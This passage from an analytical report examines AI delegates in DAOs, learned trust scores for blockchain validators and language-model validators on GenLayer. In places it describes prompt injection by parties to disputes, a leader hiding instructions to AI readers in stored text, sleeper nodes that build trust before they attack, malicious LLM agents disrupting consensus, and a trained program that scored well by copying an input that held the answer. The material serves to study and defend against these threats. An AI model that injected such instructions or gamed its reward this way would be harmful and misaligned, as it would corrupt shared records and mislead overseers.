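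Other methods, such as SybilGuard and SybilRank, look for the boundary between honest and fake accounts. They assume that honest members are well connected with one another and that few of them have links to fake accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites later work showing that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat such methods. Newcomers are often at the edge too, so a stricter test may again be hardest on them.

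### When delegation makes a group less accurate

Delegation can also make many votes depend on one judgement. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, examined a system in which members may vote or delegate their votes to someone else, who may pass them on. They assumed that one of two options is correct and that members delegate only to people who are more likely than they are to choose it.

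Even then, the group can do worse. Suppose 100 members each have a two-thirds chance of being right, and all know an expert with an 80 percent chance. If everyone votes and their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time, because more than half the members are rarely wrong at once. If all 100 lend their votes to the expert, the group is right only 80 percent of the time, because no other votes remain to correct the expert's mistakes.

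Kahng and colleagues asked whether a better rule for lending votes could avoid this problem. They studied "local" rules, under which members decide by looking only at the people they know and which of those are better informed. They proved that no local rule can meet two modest goals. The first is to beat direct voting by a fixed margin in at least some large groups. The second is that, in every group, any loss compared with direct voting should shrink to zero as the group grows.

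A rule that can beat direct voting must have members delegate their votes in some situations. Kahng and colleagues construct a network in which many members are in those situations and their votes all go to a few people, so the group is wrong whenever those few are wrong. The members cannot see this concentration of votes because each knows only a small part of the network.

A central program can avoid the problem by capping the number of votes each person receives. Kahng and colleagues designed one, called GreedyCap, and proved that it meets both goals under mild assumptions. But someone has to oversee all the delegations, so the system loses some of the independence that attracts people to it.

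Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, obtained better results without central control by changing the assumptions. Members in their models can lend votes to anyone, and their levels of competence vary at random. The models cover three patterns of behaviour:

- Members all have the same chance of lending their votes, and they choose at random among those more competent than themselves.
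- Less competent members lend their votes more often, but they choose anyone at random.
- Members all have the same chance of lending their votes, and they are somewhat more likely to choose competent people.

In all three, the largest delegate's share of the votes almost certainly shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The people who end up voting are also better informed on average, so delegation meets probabilistic versions of both goals.

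These assumptions may be realistic for people who choose among many acquaintances, but they fit a popular AI delegate badly. If 30 percent of members choose the same well-advertised agent, its share does not shrink as the DAO grows. Human delegates can become dominant too. Halpern and colleagues mention a professor in the German Pirate Party who received so many delegations that, according to *Der Spiegel*, his "vote was like a decree".

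Buterin's personal agents would not formally collect anyone else's votes. But if 10,000 members used copies of one model that always agreed and were right 80 percent of the time, the group would also be right 80 percent of the time, as if it had a single delegate.

A delegate's average record can also mislead. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) considers members who delegate their votes before public information appears, such as a security audit that is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. One expert is always right after an accurate audit but only 40 percent of the time after a misleading one, for an average of 70 percent. Everyone else is right 60 percent of the time in both cases. If they all delegate to the expert, the group is right 70 percent of the time, whereas a large group that votes directly is almost always right.

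Conversely, a group can do better when members lend their votes to people who are less accurate on average. Suppose that half the members are right 60 percent of the time whatever the audit says. The other half are always right after an accurate audit but only 30 percent of the time after a misleading one, for an average of 65 percent. If everyone votes directly after a misleading audit, an average of 45 percent of the votes are correct and the majority is usually wrong. The group does better if each member of the second half lends a vote to a different member of the first.

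Gilbert and colleagues' safest rule lets members delegate their votes only to people who are better by a set margin in both situations. Earlier guarantees for independent voters also hold under this rule, provided they still hold when members choose from a smaller pool of delegates. However, few people may qualify when the ranking reverses between the two situations.

### Why a cap on AI votes is hard to enforce

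A network might limit the damage from shared errors by capping the fraction of votes that AI can cast. In the example with 100 validators, 20 of them Byzantine, up to 13 AI validators could use the same model and fail together without breaking the guarantee, as long as the others made no mistakes.

Enforcing this cap would require a way to tell which validators use AI. A blockchain checks only that a vote carries a valid signature, and a signature looks the same whether a person or a program used the key. An operator who wants 40 AI validators could declare 13 and register the other 27 as human, so the cap would restrict only operators who declare their AI validators honestly.

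The underlying problem is the Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal participants' resources are. A cap on AI votes depends on the same kind of identity check, although Douceur's result is not about AI.

A cap on the votes each AI account may cast would bring the Sybil problem back to DAOs that count tokens. If the cap is 20,000 votes, a member with 200,000 tokens can still cast all 200,000 votes by splitting the tokens among ten accounts.

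The DAO could require members to prove that they are people. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* mentions one method, the "pseudonym party", a physical gathering where each attendee can receive one pseudonym. This limits the number of accounts per person, but it does not show who decides how to vote. A member can attend the party and then give the key to an AI agent, or ask a model how to vote and copy its answer. Even a perfect check for humans would therefore not cap the influence of AI.

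### Numbers that have to come from tests

The guarantees for AI validators depend on measured error rates. A validator might err on 5 percent of ordinary questions, but an attacker can look for hard ones. He and Yu warn that a low average error rate on normal work gives no protection against this. If a forged document raised each honest validator's error rate to 60 percent, a false entry in the example above would pass more often than not, even if the errors were otherwise independent.

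Testing models in pairs is not enough either. He and Yu point out that two networks can have the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations between validators, yet differ greatly in how often a large group fails together. To be 95 percent confident that the rate of joint failure was below 1 in 10,000, a network would need to get through about 30,000 test questions with known answers without one. He and Yu suggest repeating the tests roughly every 30 days and whenever a validator's model changes, and using stricter voting rules or human review if the results expire.

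Delegation rules need similar information about people. Gilbert and colleagues assume that members somehow know who is more competent in each situation, and suggest that a reputation system might provide this information. Such a system would have to withstand fake accounts and people who change names to escape a bad reputation.

The delegation theorems also assume that one option is correct. This is reasonable for a vote on whether a program contains a security flaw, because experts can eventually find out. It is less reasonable for a vote on whether to spend $50,000 on a conference or on software, where members may disagree because they want different things. In such a vote, a well-informed AI delegate could still vote against the wishes of the people it represents.

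## Simulations of learned trust scores

Several research groups have trained programs to help decide which validators or oracles to trust, and have tested them on simulated networks. In a simulation, researchers choose which participants cheat, so they can check whether the program finds them. Most of these programs use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it based on the results of its actions.

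*Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar, 2025) tests three learning programs against five kinds of attack on a simulated network of internet-connected devices.

### How a trust score rises and falls

Padia and colleagues give each node two running totals, α for evidence of good behaviour and β for evidence of bad behaviour. The node's trust score is

τ = α/(α + β).

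A node with α = 8 and β = 2 scores 0.8. The network classifies a node as malicious if it scores below 0.45.

A node's valid behaviour adds to α, and its invalid behaviour adds to β. If the network confirms that a node acted maliciously, the network adds to β and multiplies α by a number below 1. This erases part of the node's good record, so trust is easier to lose than to gain.

An illustration with invented amounts shows how much this matters. A node starts with α = β = 1 and behaves well 98 times, so α rises to 99 and the score to 0.99. If each bad act only added 1 to β, the node would need 121 of them to fall below 0.45. Now suppose that each confirmed malicious act halves α and adds 5 to β. Three are enough:

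| Confirmed malicious acts | α | β | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 6 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 24.75 | 11 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 12.375 | 16 | 0.44 |

The harsher rule works only if the network detects malicious acts. An undetected one may even count as good behaviour and raise the score. False accusations can also lower an honest node's score just as quickly, from 0.99 to 0.44 if the network accepts three of them as confirmed.

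### What the learning program controls

A committee of delegates approves blocks for the whole network. To choose the committee, the software draws a random number from each node's Beta distribution and picks the nodes with the highest numbers. This method is called Thompson sampling. Each distribution is a curve between 0 and 1. Its average is the node's trust score, and it narrows as evidence builds up.

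Suppose one node has α = 6 and β = 4, and another has α = 60 and β = 40. Both score 0.6. About two thirds of draws fall between 0.45 and 0.75 for the first node, and between 0.55 and 0.65 for the second. The node with the shorter record gets more very high draws, so it has a better chance of joining a small committee and showing that it is reliable.

The learning program changes only the share of nodes that serve as delegates, multiplying the current share by 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. If half of 16 nodes are delegates, its choice adds or removes at most about one. It does not set the scores or pick the delegates.

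The program's reward depends mainly on the F1 score, which measures how well the trust scores separate malicious nodes from honest ones:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of malicious nodes correctly flagged, FP the number of honest nodes wrongly flagged and FN the number of malicious nodes missed. A perfect result is 1, and 0 means the network caught no malicious nodes. The program also earns reward for keeping transactions moving and loses reward for each malicious node missed.

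Calculating this reward requires knowing which nodes are malicious. So does calculating two of the program's 16 inputs: the ratio of honest to malicious nodes, and a collusion signal based on the gap between the two groups' average scores. Padia and colleagues acknowledge that nodes in a live network are not labeled as honest or malicious.

### Results against five attacks

Five of the 16 simulated nodes were malicious, the most a network of this size can tolerate under Castro and Liskov's bound. The simplest of the three learning programs kept a table of the reward it expected from each choice in each situation. The second used a neural network instead of a table, and the third consisted of 16 linked programs, one per node, that shared what they learned. The F1 scores were as follows.

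| Attack | What the malicious nodes do | Table | Neural network | Linked programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Lower honest nodes' scores at random | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Collusive | Raise one another's scores and lower those of trusted honest nodes | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive | Switch among five tactics, favouring those that have worked | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Byzantine | Send conflicting messages and pose as several nodes each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
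| Delayed | Behave well for 25 rounds of training, then attack together | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The introduction to the paper gives 0.62 for the neural network against collusion, but the abstract and the results table both give 0.68.

An F1 score of 0.50 is poor here because flagging all 16 nodes would score 10/21, or 0.48. That would catch the five malicious nodes but wrongly flag the other 11.

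Padia and colleagues conclude that linked programs resist coordinated attackers better, because they scored 0.85 against collusion, compared with 0.68 for the single neural network. In a network this small, that difference is only a few nodes. If both methods caught all five attackers, one with two false alarms would score 0.83 and one with five would score 0.67. The experiment also used a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a simulation, so a run with another seed might have ranked the methods differently.

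A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison without learning. The trust formula might have done just as well with a fixed share of delegates. Three quite different programs all achieved perfect scores against the Byzantine attack, which hints that the formula they shared may have been mostly responsible.

### Attackers that build trust before they strike

The delayed attack defeated all three programs. The malicious nodes, often called sleepers, validated transactions correctly until the 25th round of training and built up high scores. Then they jointly drove down the scores of honest nodes. Padia and colleagues report that the network eventually classified all the honest nodes as malicious while the sleepers kept their good reputations. Catching one sleeper and wrongly flagging all 11 honest nodes would give an F1 score of 2/17, or 0.12, which is close to the published results. None of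 the programs had recovered by the 100th round.

The paper also reports F1 scores of 0.8 to 1.0 before the attack, which are hard to explain. Sleepers that behaved exactly like honest nodes should have had trust scores well above 0.45, so the network should not have flagged them. The early F1 scores are therefore weak evidence that the system worked well before the attack.

The programs may have had no way to recover, because they could change the number of delegates but could not restore an honest node's score or cancel a sleeper's accumulated credit. A better learning method with the same controls might also have failed.

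Padia and colleagues suggest resetting scores periodically, watching for sudden changes in behaviour, or requiring a longer good record before a node gains privileges. A reset removes a sleeper's credit, but it also erases the records of honest nodes and known offenders. A longer qualifying period makes the attack slower and more expensive but does not prevent it if the eventual gain is large enough. The same limit applies to the dues newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model.

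The simulated sleepers were also fairly simple, since they always woke at the same time. A real attacker could wait for an unusually large payment or for a moment when several sleepers were delegates at once.

### Three other designs

Other groups have tested trust scores on different kinds of network. Daikha, Boukharrou and colleagues scored validators on a network that admits only approved members and reaches agreement by Castro and Liskov's method (*Learning Node Trustworthiness in Permissioned Blockchain Consensus Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Nugroho, Isnanto and Bayuaji worked with a consensus method in which validators choose their own trusted peers (*Intelligent Adaptive Federated Byzantine Agreement for Robust Blockchain Consensus*, 2025). Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a program to choose oracles (*A Trust-Aware and Cost-Optimized Blockchain Oracle Selection Model with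 Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

| Study | What it was compared with | Did attackers adapt? | Did matching the majority count as honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padia and colleagues | Only other learning programs | In one attack of five | No, the simulation supplied true labels |
| Daikha and colleagues | Each validator's plain share of correct votes | No | Yes |
| Nugroho and colleagues | The same method with fixed groups of peers, and other consensus methods | No, most tests disconnected validators | Yes |
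| Zhang and colleagues | Taking turns, and two other selection methods | One attack reacted to falling scores, but none learned | No, the simulation labelled harmful acts |

### A program that could copy the answer

Daikha and colleagues simulated 20 validators over 600 rounds of voting. Three were Byzantine and voted against the correct decision in most rounds. For each validator in each round, the learning program received 11 inputs and produced a 0 or a 1. It gained a point if the output matched the network's final decision and lost a point if it did not. But the final decision was one of the 11 inputs, so the program could get a perfect score by copying it.

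The published rewards suggest that the program did copy the decision. During training, it made some choices at random to explore, and the fraction of random choices, ε, fell by 5 percent after each pass through the 12,000 records. Random choices gain and lose points equally often, so a program that otherwise always copied the decision would earn about 12,000 × (1 − ε) points per pass. This formula predicts about 6,150 points on the 15th pass, 9,290 on the 30th and 11,030 on the 50th. The actual figures were 6,124, 9,316 and 11,032. The reward would be expected to rise as random choices became rarer, so its rise is not evidence that the program was learning to judge validators.

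A separate formula produces the trust scores. It adds points for votes that match the final decision and for successful block proposals, and it subtracts points for mismatched votes, failed proposals and penalties. The three Byzantine validators scored lowest, from 57.59 to 62.23. The next lowest score was 62.44, for a validator that Daikha and colleagues describe as intermittently faulty. Their suggested cutoff of 65 would exclude all four.

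This looks much better than the baseline, a simple count that gave the Byzantine validators an average of 88 percent and the three best honest ones 89 percent. But validators that vote against the correct decision in most rounds should be correct less than half the time. Either they didn't behave as described or the baseline didn't measure what it was meant to. Otherwise, the baseline would have easily exposed the attackers.

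The better separation also depends heavily on the penalties. Daikha and colleagues list the scores again with the penalty weight doubled, so readers can calculate how many points each validator originally lost to penalties. Penalties account for about two thirds of the gap between the Byzantine validators and the top three. The paper does not give the rule for imposing them, so readers cannot tell whether the same rule would find attackers elsewhere.

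### When the majority is wrong

A score based on agreement with the majority can lower the ratings of validators that are right. On the Holesky test network, three different programs had the same wrong setting, and a large majority of validators voted for an invalid block. Such a score would have raised their ratings and lowered those of the validators that rejected the block. Validators that use a different AI model from everyone else could also be marked down when they are right.

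Nugroho and colleagues build this kind of score into federated Byzantine agreement, the consensus method used by the payment network Stellar. Each validator picks a group of peers whose agreement it will accept, and the groups must overlap enough to prevent contradictory records. In the adaptive version, a validator gets 1 for each round in which it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. An average of at least 0.85 over recent rounds makes it "trusted", while an average below 0.30 puts it on a blacklist, and the software then rebuilds the groups without it. The system follows fixed rules, although the paper's title includes the word "intelligent", and reinforcement learning appears only as a suggestion for future work.

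In simulations based partly on data from Stellar, the network kept working with up to 62 percent of its validators disconnected, whereas the conventional version can fail when about a quarter are missing. This improvement applies to validators that go offline, not to ones that send false messages. The reputation rules also stopped working when fewer than about 26 validators were active. A fallback mode then ignored reputation and had each validator choose peers at random. The most striking result, a network running on three validators, came from this mode and therefore did not depend on trust scores.

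Continuing with so few validators may also be unsafe. If the missing 62 percent were still running on the other side of a broken connection, both sides might continue separately and produce contradictory records. Nugroho and colleagues acknowledge that a validator could agree with the majority most of the time, then send harmful messages at a critical moment. This is the delayed attack again, and they did not test it.

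*PoCQ* (2026) describes a more cautious use of majority votes, for groups that train an AI model together while keeping their data private. It treats a rejected contribution as evidence of misconduct but not as proof, because the majority may reject an honest member whose data differ from everyone else's. Reputations do not change during the first rounds, when such disagreements are common. A member whose score later falls too low is suspended temporarily, then returns with its initial score. These rules limit the harm to honest dissenters, but votes still count in proportion to reputation, so a majority that repeatedly makes the same mistake could gain weight at the expense of the members who are right.

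### Choosing oracles

The program that Zhang and colleagues trained has more control than the others, since it selects an oracle for every request for data. Its reward is higher when the oracle has a better reputation and a lower price. Reputation combines the oracle's speed and success rate, its stake, and a record of harmful behaviour that counts a minor offence as 1, a moderate one as 5 and a severe one as 100.

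The simulation had 15 oracles, three of them malicious and three honest but prone to mistakes, and 6,000 artificial requests. The learning program sent 4.28 percent of requests to malicious oracles, while the best competing method sent about 7 percent. Assigning requests to the oracles in turn would send 20 percent to malicious ones. When nine of the 15 oracles were malicious, the program sent them 852 requests, compared with 1,118 for the best competitor.

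These baselines make this result more informative than the others, but the comparison was not entirely even. One baseline, BLOR, is a learning method too, but it rated oracles only by their counts of successful and failed requests. The new program also had the record of harmful acts, so some of its lead over BLOR may be due to better information.

That information would be hard to get in practice. The simulation labels acts as harmful or harmless and passes the labels to the reputation system. On a live blockchain, somebody would have to find out that a price was false, which is the same problem that oracles already have. Caldarelli mentions another prototype, by Abinivesh and colleagues, that detected fraud with 92 percent accuracy and rejected 4 percent of good data, compared with 78 percent and 12 percent for an oracle without learning. Its usefulness on a live network would also depend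 on how closely the fraud in the test resembled real fraud.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an oracle that alternates between honest and malicious behaviour. After it attacked in period 3, a standard score based on the last five periods let it return in period 8. Their version, which carries earlier scores forward, kept it out until period 32. This makes repeated attacks much less frequent but does not prevent the first one. An honest oracle that caused serious harm by accident would probably face a similar wait.

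### How far small simulations can be trusted

Small simulations are most useful for finding weaknesses. The sleepers in Padia and colleagues' test followed a simple script and still inverted the scores, so anyone who proposes a similar system should explain why it would not fail in the same way. Successes are weaker evidence, because a program that stops five scripted attacks may fail against a sixth. A success is even weaker evidence when the program receives labels that would not be available in a live network.

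Running a simulation many times reduces the influence of luck. In Padia and colleagues' setup, random variation in the starting scores could put about a third of the nodes below the 0.45 threshold before they had done anything, so the results may depend on which nodes those are. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) averages its results over 100 random seeds and reports margins of error. It tests a rating system for AI agents and finds that false ratings cause almost no wrongful accusations as long as dishonest raters are a minority. Pooled ratings stop being reliable once most raters are dishonest, which is a serious limit for any network where one party can open many accounts.

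But more runs do not make a simulated attacker more realistic. A stronger test of Padia and colleagues' design would compare the learning programs with the same trust formula and a fixed share of delegates, hide the true labels from the programs, and let the sleepers choose when to attack. It would also use hundreds or thousands of nodes, since a method that works on 16 may become too slow or behave differently at that scale.

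## Experiments with language models as validators

The validators in these simulations followed scripts. Other projects use language models as validators, so they need a way to reach agreement even when honest validators give different answers.

In GenLayer, a blockchain project built to use language models as validators, each model judges a claim and conventional software counts the votes. In two laboratory experiments, models instead had to reach agreement by exchanging messages, and they often failed.

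### How different answers can count as agreement

On Ethereum, every validator computes the result of a payment, and the results have to match. On GenLayer, one validator, called the leader, proposes an answer, and the others vote on whether it is acceptable. Their models may word their own answers differently, but those answers affect only their votes. If the leader's answer passes, every computer records it word for word.

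The programmer who writes the contract decides what counts as acceptable. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* describes five kinds of test.

| Test | Example | A validator accepts the leader's answer if |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Data from another blockchain | its own result is identical |
| Same decision | The result of a sports match | the winner and score are identical, whatever the explanation |
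| Numerical tolerance | A price | the two prices differ by no more than 2 percent |
| Comparison by a model | An account of an event | its model finds the two answers equivalent under the contract's rule |
| Check against the source | A summary of an article | its model finds that the summary meets set criteria |

A tolerance gives the leader some discretion. If the true price of ether is $2,200, honest validators will accept any price from about $2,157 to $2,244. If a contract should sell a borrower's collateral only when the price is below $2,170, a dishonest leader could trigger the sale by reporting $2,160.

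A dishonest leader could also exploit stored text that validators don't compare. In GenLayer's sample contract for sports results, validators check the winner and the score but not the leader's written analysis, which the contract stores with them. The leader could use the analysis to attach false statements to a correct result, or instructions aimed at any AI agent that reads the record later.

Programmers can also remove the protection altogether. GenLayer's introduction *Optimistic Democracy* (May 2025) presents switching off the test and trusting the leader as a way to save on fees. But the company's technical documentation warns that if a validator accepts everything, a single malicious computer can set any result.

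### A flood claim on GenLayer

Suppose that a contract should pay a farmer $10,000 if a river flooded a named village in March. The claim would go through these steps:

1. The farmer submits the claim, and the network picks five validators at random. One becomes the leader.
2. The leader's software fetches a web page named in the contract, and its language model answers that the village did not flood.
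3. The other validators fetch the page and put the question to their own models, which may come from different companies. Each compares its answer with the leader's and submits an encrypted vote, so the others cannot copy it.
4. The leader releases the decryption keys and the data from its run, and the validators reveal their votes.
5. If a majority accepts the answer, it stands for the time being. If a majority rejects it, a new leader tries. If the validators still cannot agree, the claim is "undetermined" and the contract's records stay as they were.
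6. An accepted answer enters a "finality window", during which anyone can appeal.
7. If nobody appeals before the window closes, the answer becomes permanent.

The models may have confused the village with another of the same name, so the farmer appeals and posts a bond. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators join the group and first decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader proposes an answer, and the old and new validators vote on it together. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators, until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. The farmer earns a reward if the appeal succeeds and may lose the bond if it fails.

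All of these appeals go to more AI validators, and none requires a person to look at the evidence. To appeal, somebody also has to notice the mistake in time and afford the bond, which may be hard for a farmer with a small claim.

Mistakes can be reversed during the appeal window. If an appeal overturns a result, the network recomputes later transactions that depended on it, according to GenLayer's *Finality*. Recomputing them would not recover money that a contract on another blockchain had already paid out, so such a contract should wait for the final result. A user who needs a quick answer, such as a DAO in an emergency, can pay for all validators to judge a question at once and skip the wait, provided no earlier AI judgment is still open to appeal.

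### How much protection five validators give

To take part, a validator must deposit at least 42,000 GEN, the network's own token. At most 1,000 validators can be active, and those with the largest stakes have priority. The chance of selection for a case depends on a weight, which GenLayer defines as

*W* = (0.6*s* + 0.4*d*)^0.5,

where *s* is the validator's own stake and *d* is the stake that others have lent it. Because of the square root, doubling the stake raises the weight by only about 41 percent. GenLayer intends this to stop large holders from dominating.

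The same formula gives an advantage to anyone who poses as several validators. An operator with 168,000 GEN in one validator has a weight of about 317. Splitting those tokens among four validators, each with the minimum stake, raises the combined weight to about 635, so the operator is selected twice as often. Making weight directly proportional to stake, as many DAOs do with tokens, would remove this advantage but restore the full influence of large holders.

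A small group is also easier to capture than a whole network. If an attacker holds 20 percent of the total weight and the five draws are roughly independent, the attacker gets at least three of the five seats in about 6 percent of cases. With one third of the weight, the figure is 21 percent. Castro and Liskov's guarantee does not apply here because it assumes a limit on the number of faulty validators in the voting group, and random selection can exceed that limit.

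Appeals reduce the danger. If the attacker with 20 percent of the weight has captured three of the five seats and an appeal adds six validators, the attacker needs at least three of the new seats to keep a majority. The chance of getting them is about 10 percent.

Appeals help much less against mistakes that validators share. GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that a majority of independent judges is more likely to be right than any one of them, provided that each is right more often than not. Five validators that each err independently on 5 percent of questions would return a wrong majority about once in 860 cases. But in the flood example, the validators all read the same web page. If that page is wrong once in 100 cases, the network will be wrong about that often, even with five different models, and a larger group on appeal will read the same page. Validators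 that use the same model also share mistakes, as in the earlier calculation with 100 validators. A contract could require several independent sources, but the sources would then disagree in more cases.

Penalties do little to improve validators' judgment. GenLayer lists two grounds for slashing: missing the deadline to process a transaction and missing the deadline to respond to an appeal. Its staking rules add a third, supporting "fraudulent transactions". A validator that runs a cheap, inaccurate model but always answers promptly breaks neither deadline rule. Punishing wrong answers could hurt honest dissenters in the same way as trust scores based on the majority. Checking which model a validator ran is a separate technical problem.

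### Test networks and the comparison with UMA

GenLayer opened its first test network, Asimov, in June 2025. TokenPost reported that the project aimed to launch its main network by the end of that year. On a later test network, Bradbury, validators choose and tune their own models, according to Encapsulate's *Genlayer Bradbury Testnet*. Test networks can show whether the software works, but they are a poor test of validators' honesty because attackers have little to steal.

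One proposed use is to settle prediction markets on events such as elections, where somebody has to declare the outcome. UMA, an oracle that many such markets use, relies on people to resolve disputes. In its May 2025 introduction, GenLayer gives the following comparison:

| | UMA | GenLayer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 98 hours for a dispute | Less than an hour for a transaction |
| Cost | $4,000 to $100,000 | Usually less than $1 |

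These are the company's claims, and they compare different things. The UMA figure is the longest a disputed question can take, while the GenLayer figure appears to describe an ordinary transaction. A fair comparison would be between a UMA dispute and a GenLayer case that went through several appeals, or between undisputed questions on both systems.

The company also says its method is more accurate but gives no error rate. Even a low average error rate would not be enough, because most bets have obvious outcomes and people dispute the hard ones.

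GenLayer's sample contract for sports results illustrates some likely errors. A model can return a winner, a draw, or a code for "not finished", which leaves the bet open. If the results page shows a half-time score without a clear label, several models might take it for the final result. If the organizers later disqualify the winner, the models may report the page correctly while the traders argue over what the bet meant. More validators might catch the misread score, but the dispute over the disqualification requires clearer terms. A useful trial would replay old disputes and count wrong answers separately from refusals to answer, since a refusal delays payment while a wrong answer may send the money to the wrong people.

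### Internet Court

The GenLayer Foundation also wants to settle disputes between AI agents that trade for people or companies. On July 10, 2026, it launched Internet Court with a group of 27 companies, including the cryptocurrency exchange OKX and the wallet provider MetaMask. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) describes it as an open standard that combines payments, escrow (holding money until both sides have done their part) and dispute resolution.

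Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026), an entry in a directory of tools for AI agents, describes a tool for resolving disputes, an early version of which existed in March 2026. The two sides write down a statement to be decided, guidelines for judging it and the kinds of evidence they will accept. If they later agree on the outcome, the case closes immediately. Otherwise they submit evidence, and an AI jury on GenLayer finds for one side or the other or returns "undetermined". An undetermined verdict leaves the dispute unresolved unless the agreement already specifies who gets the money in that case. The tool ran on Base Sepolia, a test network, and the directory showed four installations.

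The jury would face a harder task than the validators in the flood example, where the contract named the source in advance. Two parties with money at stake would supply the text that the jury's models read, so both would have a reason to try prompt injection. GenLayer says it filters inputs to reduce such attacks and that the same text is unlikely to fool several different models. Both defences are plausible, but neither comes with a measured failure rate.

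Le (2026) reports in *27 Institutions Back Internet Court for AI-Agent Disputes* that, despite the name "court", the foundation did not confirm whether rulings would be binding, explain how they would take effect on a blockchain or name a legal jurisdiction. Rulings would have force, whatever their legal status, if they could release money from escrow. Otherwise, they would be closer to advice. It is also unsettled who pays when an agent causes a loss. Le lists the user, the developer, the protocol the agent dealt with and the framework it ran on as candidates.

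### Models that had to agree on a number

GenLayer's validators vote without discussing the case. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested what happens when models must reach agreement among themselves. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a reason, read a summary of the others' proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success only if all honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

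The agents had no preference for which number was chosen. Without attackers, a conventional program could reach agreement in one exchange by having everyone adopt the lowest starting number. The models succeeded in only 41.6 percent of 600 games without attackers. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 percent, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 percent. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 percent of games and groups of 16 in 33.3 percent.

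Warning agents that some of them might be malicious can also make agreement harder. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4 percent of games when the instructions did not mention malicious agents and in 59.1 percent when they warned that some might be present, although there were none.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones that used Qwen3-14B. A single malicious agent made the success rate collapse. Most failed games ran out of time, and the honest agents rarely agreed on an invalid number. In a blockchain, such failures would stall decisions more often than corrupt them.

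These attackers were weaker than the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem because they had to send everyone the same message. Groups with up to three attackers were also within the classical limit, since 11 agents can tolerate three Byzantine ones. However, the stopping rule helped the attackers somewhat. If one attacker refused to stop, six of the eight honest agents had to vote to end the game. If four refused, all eight had to, so one hesitant honest agent could keep the game going.

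### What a classical filter repaired

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The agents saw only the previous round's proposals, and success meant that all honest agents held the same number at the end. Under the classical bound, 15 honest agents can tolerate seven malicious ones, but the prompted models failed well before that. With six malicious agents, they failed in all 30 trials, whether the limit was 10, 20 or 30 rounds, with ten trials at each limit.

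The remedy was a simple filter that long predates language models. Before an honest agent's model sees the proposals, the software sorts them and removes the *f* lowest and *f* highest, where *f* is the number of malicious agents to guard against. For example, if seven agents propose 1, 22, 24, 25, 25, 27 and 49, and *f* is 2, the model sees only 24, 25 and 25. The filter discards two honest proposals, but the remaining ones are close together, so agreement is easier.

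In one test, the filter removed six values from each end while the number of malicious agents was zero, two or four. The honest agents agreed in all ten trials in each case. Without the filter, they agreed in six, three and two trials out of ten, respectively. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72 percent, but the difference is large and appeared at other settings too. The test also shows that the filter works with a safe upper limit on the number of attackers and doesn't require the exact number.

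The filter worked even with more than seven malicious agents. This is consistent with the classical bound, which rules out a guarantee against every possible attacker. The attackers in this experiment pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter cuts, and nobody had told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that attackers could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range. The filter added little on a second network, where agents heard from only some of the others and already agreed most of the time.

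The filter removes extreme numbers, but many questions for a blockchain don't have numerical answers. If validators must say whether a village flooded, they answer yes or no, and a false answer looks just like an honest one. The filter would also help honest models agree on the wrong answer if most of them had misread the evidence. The main lesson for network designers is to let fixed software handle as much of the agreement as possible and use models only where a question needs judgment.

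Both experiments used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The gap between the two Qwen3 models suggests that ability matters a great deal, and the leading models of late 2026 may well handle the game easily when there are no attackers. The results with attackers are harder to extrapolate, because a better model can also be a more effective attacker.

### Scoring several answers instead of voting on one

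GenLayer's validators vote on one leader's answer at a time, so they may accept a mediocre answer without seeing a better one. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) proposes a leaderless system called DecentLLMs. Several "worker" models answer a question at the same time. Several "evaluator" models then give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as consistency with known facts, absence of invented facts and sound reasoning. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

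To limit the influence of dishonest evaluators, the system does not average their scores. It treats each evaluator's five scores as a point in five-dimensional space and looks for the geometric median, the point *z* with the smallest total distance to all the others:

minimize ‖*z* − *A*₁‖ + ‖*z* − *A*₂‖ + … + ‖*z* − *A*ₙ‖,

where *A*ₖ is the point for evaluator *k* and *n* is the number of evaluators. With one criterion instead of five, this is the ordinary median. One evaluator who gives 0 instead of 80 can drag an average down a long way but usually moves the median much less.

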